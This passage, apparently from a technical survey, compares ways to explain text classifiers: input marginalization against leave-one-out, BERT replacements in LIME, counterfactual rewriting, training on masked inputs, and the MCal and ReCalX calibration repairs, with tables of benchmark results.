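When a classifier is very confident, input marginalization can in principle give a predictable word a score well above zero, so Pham and colleagues' claim that such scores are always near zero is too strong. In one of their examples, the classifier's confidence is 0.9996 and the highest-scoring word, "intriguing", gets about 5 bits. A word as predictable as "stepping" could get at most 5.75 bits there. It would reach that limit only if every other candidate lowered the probability to zero, which is unlikely for alternatives such as "rolling" and "casting".

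Using log-odds also doesn't change the ranking of words within a text, so "stepping" would still rank below any word whose replacements lower the average probability by more than 0.0207. Tests that erase the top-ranked words use only this ranking, so the looser limit doesn't help in those tests.

Rare replacements can also dominate the score when the classifier is very confident. Suppose it gives a review a probability of 0.999, and the only replacement that matters is "not", which has a likelihood of 0.002 and lowers the probability to 0.457. That replacement alone gives the original word a score of about one bit.

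### Whether a predictable word matters

Harbecke acknowledges that the language model sometimes predicts the original word with very high probability, and argues that the word then adds negligible information. This is reasonable if we want to measure how much information a word adds to its context. Someone who reads "a good ___ stone for director Sprecher" can already guess the missing word, so seeing it hardly changes what they expect the classifier to output.

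But developers usually want to know whether the classifier uses the word. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 1 if it contains "stepping" and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives "stepping" a score of 1, which is how much the probability falls when we remove the word. The replacement method gives it a score of 0.0207, even though no other word affects the output. Harbecke's defence therefore works for explanations of the information in the text, but not for explanations of how this classifier uses it. Conditional and marginal Shapley values differ in the same way.

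Leaving the original word out of the average would remove the limit, because the score would then be f(x) − a, which doesn't depend on q. Pham and colleagues object that this brings back unnatural text. The next most likely words for the gap are "rolling" (probability 0.005) and "casting" (0.002), and neither makes much sense in the review.

Replacing whole phrases may be more useful than replacing single words. In "hot air balloons", BERT predicts each word from the rest of the text with a probability of at least 0.96, so no single word can get a high score when the score is a change in the classifier's probability. BERT should be much less certain if we hide all three. Kim and colleagues describe how to replace two or more words by filling the first gap and then predicting the next word from the text completed so far, although the number of combinations grows quickly.

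### Comparing replacement with deletion

Kim and colleagues didn't compare their method with leave-one-out that just deletes each word. Pham and colleagues added this comparison, using BERT classifiers and two versions of the deletion curve. The table shows the area under the curve, where lower is better.

| Dataset | How the test changes the text | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
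| SST-2 | Deletes words | 0.4732 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2 | Replaces words using BERT | 0.4922 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI | Deletes words | 0.3912 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI | Replaces words using BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3328 |

Each method scores better than the other when the test changes the text the way that method does. The same reversal occurred on SST-2 when RoBERTa supplied the replacements. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that their explanations are more faithful.

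Pham and colleagues next used ROAR, in which lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better explanation. They either deleted the top-ranked words or replaced them using BERT, and trained five classifiers for each condition.

| Change to the top-ranked words | Accuracy, leave-one-out | Accuracy, input marginalization | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% | 74.59 | 76.22 | 0.037 |
| Delete 20% | 68.94 | 70.07 | 0.174 |
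| Delete 30% | 67.89 | 66.54 | 0.197 |
| Replace 10% | 76.79 | 77.36 | 0.267 |
| Replace 20% | 71.95 | 71.56 | 0.631 |
| Replace 30% | 67.62 | 67.68 | 0.925 |

Both methods did far better than random selection, which left accuracy at 89.22 percent after 10 percent of the words were removed. Only the first comparison between the two methods is statistically significant, and it favours leave-one-out. If there were no real difference between them, six independent comparisons would still have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The results don't establish that leave-one-out is better, but they give no reason to do the extra computation that replacement requires.

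Leave-one-out also agreed better with the words that human annotators had highlighted, which is a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Its F1 score was 0.534 on SST, compared with 0.519 for input marginalization. The gap was larger on MultiRC, at 0.232 compared with 0.093. Input marginalization found 6 percent of the highlighted tokens there, while leave-one-out found 29 percent. This fits the objection about predictable words, since the long passages in MultiRC make missing words easier to guess.

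In the last test, Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's final layer with random numbers. On SST-2, this changed the sign of 71.4 percent of the leave-one-out scores and 62.3 percent of the input marginalization scores. They regard the smaller change for input marginalization as a serious flaw. Harbecke's argument suggests a different reading, in which a word that adds almost no information to its context should have a score close to zero for nearly any classifier.

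These comparisons used a faster version of input marginalization that considered only the ten most likely tokens for each gap. On SST-2, its scores had an average correlation of just 0.72 with the original version's. The two versions performed similarly on the deletion curves, but Pham and colleagues used only the faster one in the other tests, where the original might have done somewhat better or worse.

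They give two reasons why realistic replacements didn't help. One is the limit on predictable words, and the other is that deleting a single word does little damage anyway, judging by the small accuracy losses they measured.

### Replacements in LIME

LIME removes about half the words from a text, so it should benefit more from realistic replacements. Pham and colleagues tested this by filling every gap in LIME's samples with BERT's most likely token. They used only one token per gap because averaging over many combinations would have taken too long.

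The new version did better than ordinary LIME in all nine ROAR comparisons, which combined three ways of changing the text with three percentages of words. Lower accuracy after deletion is better in this test. Deleting the top 10 percent of words left accuracy at 73.99 percent for the new version and 75.51 percent for ordinary LIME, and deleting 30 percent left it at 70.82 and 77.45 percent. The smallest of the nine gaps, though, was 0.09 points.

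The largest gap is harder to interpret because, with ordinary LIME's rankings, accuracy rose from 75.30 to 77.45 percent when the share of deleted words rose from 20 to 30 percent. Losing more information shouldn't make the task easier, so the pattern of missing words may have helped the new classifiers predict the label.

The replacements didn't make LIME's explanations more plausible. The F1 score for agreement with human highlights on SST fell slightly, from 0.568 to 0.557, and training BERT further on SST-2 didn't help. Realistic replacements therefore seem to improve LIME on one kind of test, but the improvement is much less clear for methods that change only one word.

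### Rewriting a text to change its label

Language models can also rewrite part of a text to produce a counterfactual, a version that gets a different label with as few changes as possible. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, MiCE, which searches for edits that change the classifier's prediction and uses them as the explanation.

More recent work combines counterfactuals with lists of important words. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), a language model chooses the three most important words in a customer review. It then receives a minimally edited version of the review with a different rating and can revise its choice. In another prompt, the model gets a review with some words hidden and must fill the gaps so that the overall sentiment becomes positive, without changing anything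 else.

*FitCF* (2025) uses importance scores to produce the counterfactuals. An attribution method finds the words that matter most to a BERT classifier, and a language model uses them to write a new version of the text. The same classifier then labels the new version to check whether the label has changed. This check is necessary because a language model's edits reflect its own predictions of what should change the label, which may have little to do with how the classifier works.

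A counterfactual search can use any replacement, however unlikely, so it avoids the limit on predictable words. In the "great fun" example, input marginalization gives "not" a weight of only 0.002, but a search for a different label could choose it immediately. But the result is harder to turn into scores for individual words. If a model changes "painfully dull" to "surprisingly funny" and the label changes, we can't tell how much each edit contributed without testing them separately.

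Natural-looking replacements can still be unusual inputs for a particular classifier. *Noiser* (2025) argues that replacing even one token can move a text off-distribution. It instead adds a limited amount of noise to the tokens' vectors and measures how much noise can be added to each token before the prediction changes. Harbecke and Alt would probably object, because they argue that a vector that doesn't belong to any token can't occur in real text.

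Some researchers still replace words with a fixed token. Qin and colleagues claim that their mask token removes a word's meaning without creating off-distribution effects, but this is doubtful for a model that was never trained to predict masked words.

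## Training or recalibrating the classifier for erased inputs

Developers can adapt the classifier so that texts with missing words become normal inputs, instead of replacing each erased word with a likely alternative to try to keep the text normal. They can train the classifier on texts with missing words, or leave the network as it is and correct its outputs afterwards.

### Training on texts with most of the words missing

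Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. They choose the tokens at random rather than with an explanation method, because some of those methods need thousands of classifier runs per text, which is too slow during training.

They tested this by training BERT on SNLI, with ten random seeds for each of four removal operations: mask tokens, deletion, zero vectors and blocked attention. They then measured accuracy with random tokens missing, as they had for ordinary classifiers. The extra training improved accuracy by up to 22.9 points and removed most of the differences between the operations. With 80 percent of the tokens missing, blocked attention and zero vectors differed by only 2.23 points.

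A fifth operation fills the gaps with BERT's predictions and averages the results, as input marginalization does. It was too slow to use in training, so Hase and colleagues tested it only on ordinary classifiers. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best operation, which is surprising for a method meant to produce realistic text. This is probably because BERT has to fill in much of the sentence when many words are missing, and the words it adds can support a different label. The result is therefore weak evidence about replacing a single word.

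Counterfactual Training barely affected accuracy on full texts, but its effect on explanation scores depended on the method and the dataset. The table shows some results in percentage points (higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better).

| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, extra training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
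| SNLI, LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| SNLI, Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.15 | −1.56 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 20.78 | 9.05 | 16.80 | 12.20 |

On SNLI, LIME did worse on both tests after the extra training, while Integrated Gradients did better on both. Hase and colleagues argue against preferring an ordinary classifier because its explanations score higher, since those scores can come from its odd responses to fragments. They acknowledge that their training may not completely remove the influence of the random seed.

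The training copies don't match leave-one-out inputs very well, because every copy is missing at least half its tokens, whereas leave-one-out removes one word.

### Masking any share of the tokens

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* describes a similar procedure that covers this case. During fine-tuning, the researchers leave half of each batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent, with every rate equally likely, and mask that share of the tokens at random. For a 20-token review in that half, this masks exactly one token about one time in twenty.

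They also test whether the masked texts are still unusual for the resulting model:

1. Mask the validation set (labelled texts kept out of training) at random in the same way, run the model on it and record the range of values that each number inside the network takes.
2. Mask a test text according to an explanation, and calculate a p-value for each internal number. A small p-value means that the number would be unusually high or low for a randomly masked text.
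3. Combine the p-values into one for the text, and then combine those into one for the whole test set.

The last step uses Simes's method, which sorts n p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by n/i and takes the smallest result. A low value is evidence that the masked texts are off-distribution, but the researchers point out that a high value doesn't prove they are in-distribution, because a statistical test can fail to detect a real difference.

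If the texts pass, the researchers measure faithfulness with the recursive version of ROAR but without the retraining, so they test the model that developers would use. They applied this test to two sizes of RoBERTa, 16 datasets and nine explanation methods, with five random seeds. In general, methods that mask tokens, such as leave-one-out, were more faithful than gradient methods.

This is encouraging for leave-one-out, but the test still favors it because both work by masking text, and making masked texts familiar to the classifier doesn't remove that advantage. Another of the nine methods has an even bigger advantage because it searches for the masking order that scores best on the test.

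### How extra training changes the reasons

Training on incomplete texts can change which words a classifier relies on. In the earlier example, "Sherlock" always appears next to "Holmes", but the classifier labels a film description as a detective story only if it contains "Holmes". So leave-one-out gives "Holmes" a score of 1 and "Sherlock" a score of 0.

If we train this classifier on masked copies with their original labels, some copies will contain "Sherlock" and a masked "Holmes" but still be labeled "detective". The classifier should learn that either name is enough, and leave-one-out will then give each name a score of 0. The explanations before and after this training are both accurate, but they describe classifiers with different rules.

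This is a problem for someone investigating why an existing classifier rejected an application last month, but not for developers who deploy the newly trained one. Measuring accuracy on full texts doesn't resolve the problem, because the two detective classifiers give the same label to every real description.

### MCal: correcting a frozen classifier's outputs

Sridhar and colleagues presented a cheaper repair, MCal, at the ICLR conference in 2026. They leave the classifier's weights unchanged and add a small correction to its logits:

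corrected logits = Wz + b

In the affine map Wz + b, z is the list of logits, W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. With four labels, W has 16 numbers and b has 4, so there are only 20 numbers to fit.

To fit them, Sridhar and colleagues run the classifier on full inputs and on copies with some features erased. They choose W and b to minimise the average of

−log softmax(Wz′ + b) for label c

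where z′ contains the logits for the erased copy and c is the label that the classifier predicted for the full input. The target is always this label with a probability of 1, even if the classifier originally gave it only 0.6.

The loss for one example is log Σ exp(uⱼ) − u_c, where u is the vector of corrected logits. This loss is convex in W and b because the first term is convex in u, the second is linear in u, and u changes linearly with W and b. Any solution that can't be improved by small changes therefore has the lowest possible loss. In one set of experiments, each fit took at most five seconds. But even the solution with the lowest loss may not improve the explanations.

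For text, Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate map for each erasure rate from 0 to 90 percent in steps of 10. When explaining a prediction, they apply the map fit for the closest rate.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA and MedMCQA, two collections of multiple-choice medical questions, replacing erased words with "UNKWORDS". The table shows the missingness bias, the shift in how often the model predicts each label. Lower is better.

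| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Delete the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Block attention to the words | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Retrain on inputs with words erased | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

MCal reduced the bias much more than retraining did, but it used a separate map for each erasure rate, while a single retrained model covered all rates. Sridhar and colleagues note that a single MCal map usually does worse than retraining. They checked this most closely on tabular data, where retraining is easy.

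A low bias also doesn't show whether individual answers are right. In a multiple-choice test, part of the original bias may be a tendency to choose a particular letter when words are missing. Correcting that is useful, but it shows little about whether the model's answers reflect the meaning of the remaining words. It is more reassuring that accuracy on MedQA did not fall at any erasure rate.

### Whether MCal improves explanations

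Sridhar and colleagues measured the quality of LIME and SHAP explanations only on brain scans. Sufficiency improved with MCal, meaning the parts of a scan selected by the explanations preserved more of the classifier's confidence. But MCal trains the outputs for incomplete scans to match the original label, which could improve sufficiency for almost any selection. A comparison with randomly selected parts would show how much of the improvement comes from better explanations.

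The classifier's confidence also fell less when they removed the selected parts, which they interpret as greater robustness. DeYoung and colleagues would call the same result lower comprehensiveness and count it against the explanation.

The evidence on text is a case study of GPT-4o-mini. In one MedQA question about a drug's side effects, MCal raised LIME's score for "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of the correct answer, and lowered the score for "suprapubic", which describes a location in the body. This makes the explanation more plausible, but Sridhar and colleagues say that medical experts still need to check it and that its faithfulness needs further testing.

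MCal may also do less for leave-one-out than for LIME. Suppose erasing any word from a review lowers the log-odds of the positive label by 1, in addition to the effect of the word's meaning. Every leave-one-out score is then too high by 1. MCal could remove this shared error, but the words are already ranked correctly.

Damage that depends on which word is erased is much harder to correct. Erasing "dull" from "The film was painfully dull" leaves a fragment, which may get an unreliable output, while erasing "painfully" leaves a normal sentence. Both texts are missing one word out of five, so MCal applies the same map to both. The map receives only the logits, which don't necessarily indicate which text is damaged.

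### Calibrating confidence for each amount of erasure

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the texts it gives a 0.8 probability of being positive, 80 percent should be positive. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) argue that explanations require the classifier to be calibrated on erased inputs too.

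Their main theorem concerns the importance of a set of features across a whole dataset. They measure how much the classifier's average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct label) falls when it has these features, compared with having every feature erased. They prove that

importance = information + baseline bias − calibration error

The first term is how much information the classifier's output gives about the correct label. The second is the difference between its output for a fully erased input and the true label frequencies. If half of all reviews are positive but the classifier gives an empty review a 0.95 probability of being positive, this term adds about 0.83 to the importance of every set of words. The third is the calibration error when only the chosen features remain. With perfect calibration, the second and third terms are zero and only the first remains.

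They also give a bound for individual explanations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

mean squared error of the scores ≤ 2 × largest calibration error + √(8 ln(1/δ))

where the error is the difference from the scores that a perfectly calibrated classifier would give. This bound is too loose to be useful for leave-one-out. For 95 percent confidence, the square root alone is 4.9. Scores based on probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared error can't exceed 4 however bad the calibration is.

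Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, divides all the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. They fit a separate temperature for each range of erasure rates, using the true labels. They needed only 200 validation examples per dataset, with ten erased copies of each for every range. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which label has the highest probability, so ReCalX preserves the classifier's predictions. For the same reason, unlike MCal, it can't correct a shift towards one label.

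The experiments used tabular data and photographs, not text. For one image classifier, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.008. Fitting one temperature on complete photographs instead raised it to 0.306, so a classifier calibrated on normal inputs may still be badly calibrated on erased ones. ReCalX also made explanations more stable under small changes to the photographs. In a remove-and-retrain test on electricity price data, removing the three highest-ranked features increased the loss by 33 percent with ReCalX and 24 percent without it.

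ReCalX can't improve the leave-one-out ranking when there are only two labels. All the shortened texts have the same share of words missing, so they get the same temperature, and dividing their log-odds by the same number doesn't change their order. In the earlier example, "dull" scores 0.55 and "painfully" 0.05. With a temperature of 2 for the full and shortened texts, the scores become 0.36 and 0.06. Rankings from LIME and Shapley values can change, because these methods combine texts with different shares of their words missing.

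### The right output for an incomplete text

These repairs depend on what a classifier should output when words are missing. MCal's target is the label of the full text, even if the decisive word is gone. The entropy regularization that Feng and colleagues used instead rewards a model for being uncertain about texts that input reduction has shortened. Each target is right for only some texts.

| Remaining text | Label of the full text | Sensible output |
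|---|---|---|
| The plot drags and the jokes are (mask) | Negative | Negative |
| The film was (mask) | Negative | Uncertain |
| The film was good (after deleting "not") | Negative | Positive |

Keeping the original label makes sense if the remaining input still contains enough evidence, as in the first row or in a brain scan where the tumour is still visible. An uncertain target makes sense in the second row and for a question that has shrunk to "did". Neither target works in the third row, where the deletion has produced an ordinary review with the opposite meaning.

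The conflict is smaller than it looks, because training averages over many examples. Suppose 100 training reviews become "The film was (mask)", and 60 of them are negative. If every copy keeps its original label, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives this text a 0.6 probability of being negative. Training therefore makes the classifier uncertain when the remaining words carry little information. With entropy regularization, the ideal output would be 0.5.

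Entropy regularization and training with the original labels differ mainly on fragments that carry information. If 90 of 100 reviews reduced to "dull" are negative, training with the original labels pushes the classifier towards a 0.9 probability of negative, while entropy regularization pushes it towards 0.5 if "dull" is among the shortened texts it uses. The original labels are better if the classifier will have to work with incomplete text, or if we want to know how much information the word carries. Entropy regularization is safer if people will treat high confidence as a sign that the text makes sense.

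MCal can't adjust its output to each fragment this precisely, because it gives the same output for any two texts with the same logits. Suppose "The film was (mask)" and a shortened review full of complaints produce the same logits. If 90 percent of the texts with those logits keep their original label, both will get a probability of about 0.9, even though the first is uninformative. Training the whole network can separate the two texts, but it may also change what the classifier bases its predictions on.

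### Models available only through a company's server

Developers who can only send text to a company's model can't retrain it themselves on masked texts. They can still use MCal and ReCalX if the company returns a score for every answer option, as Sridhar and colleagues assumed in their GPT-4o-mini example.

A developer can measure missingness bias even if the company returns only the predicted label, because the formula uses nothing else. For instance, they could compare how often the model predicts each label for 500 reviews before and after random words are removed. Running this test once with the words deleted and once with a visible placeholder in their place would show which method shifts the predictions less.

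Estimating leave-one-out scores is harder because a single answer contains no probability. If the model's answers vary, the developer can send the same text many times and count how often it gets each label. With 100 answers per text, the standard error of the difference in a label's frequency between two texts is up to 0.07. A 20-word review would need 2,100 requests, and many of the smaller scores would still be hard to distinguish from zero.
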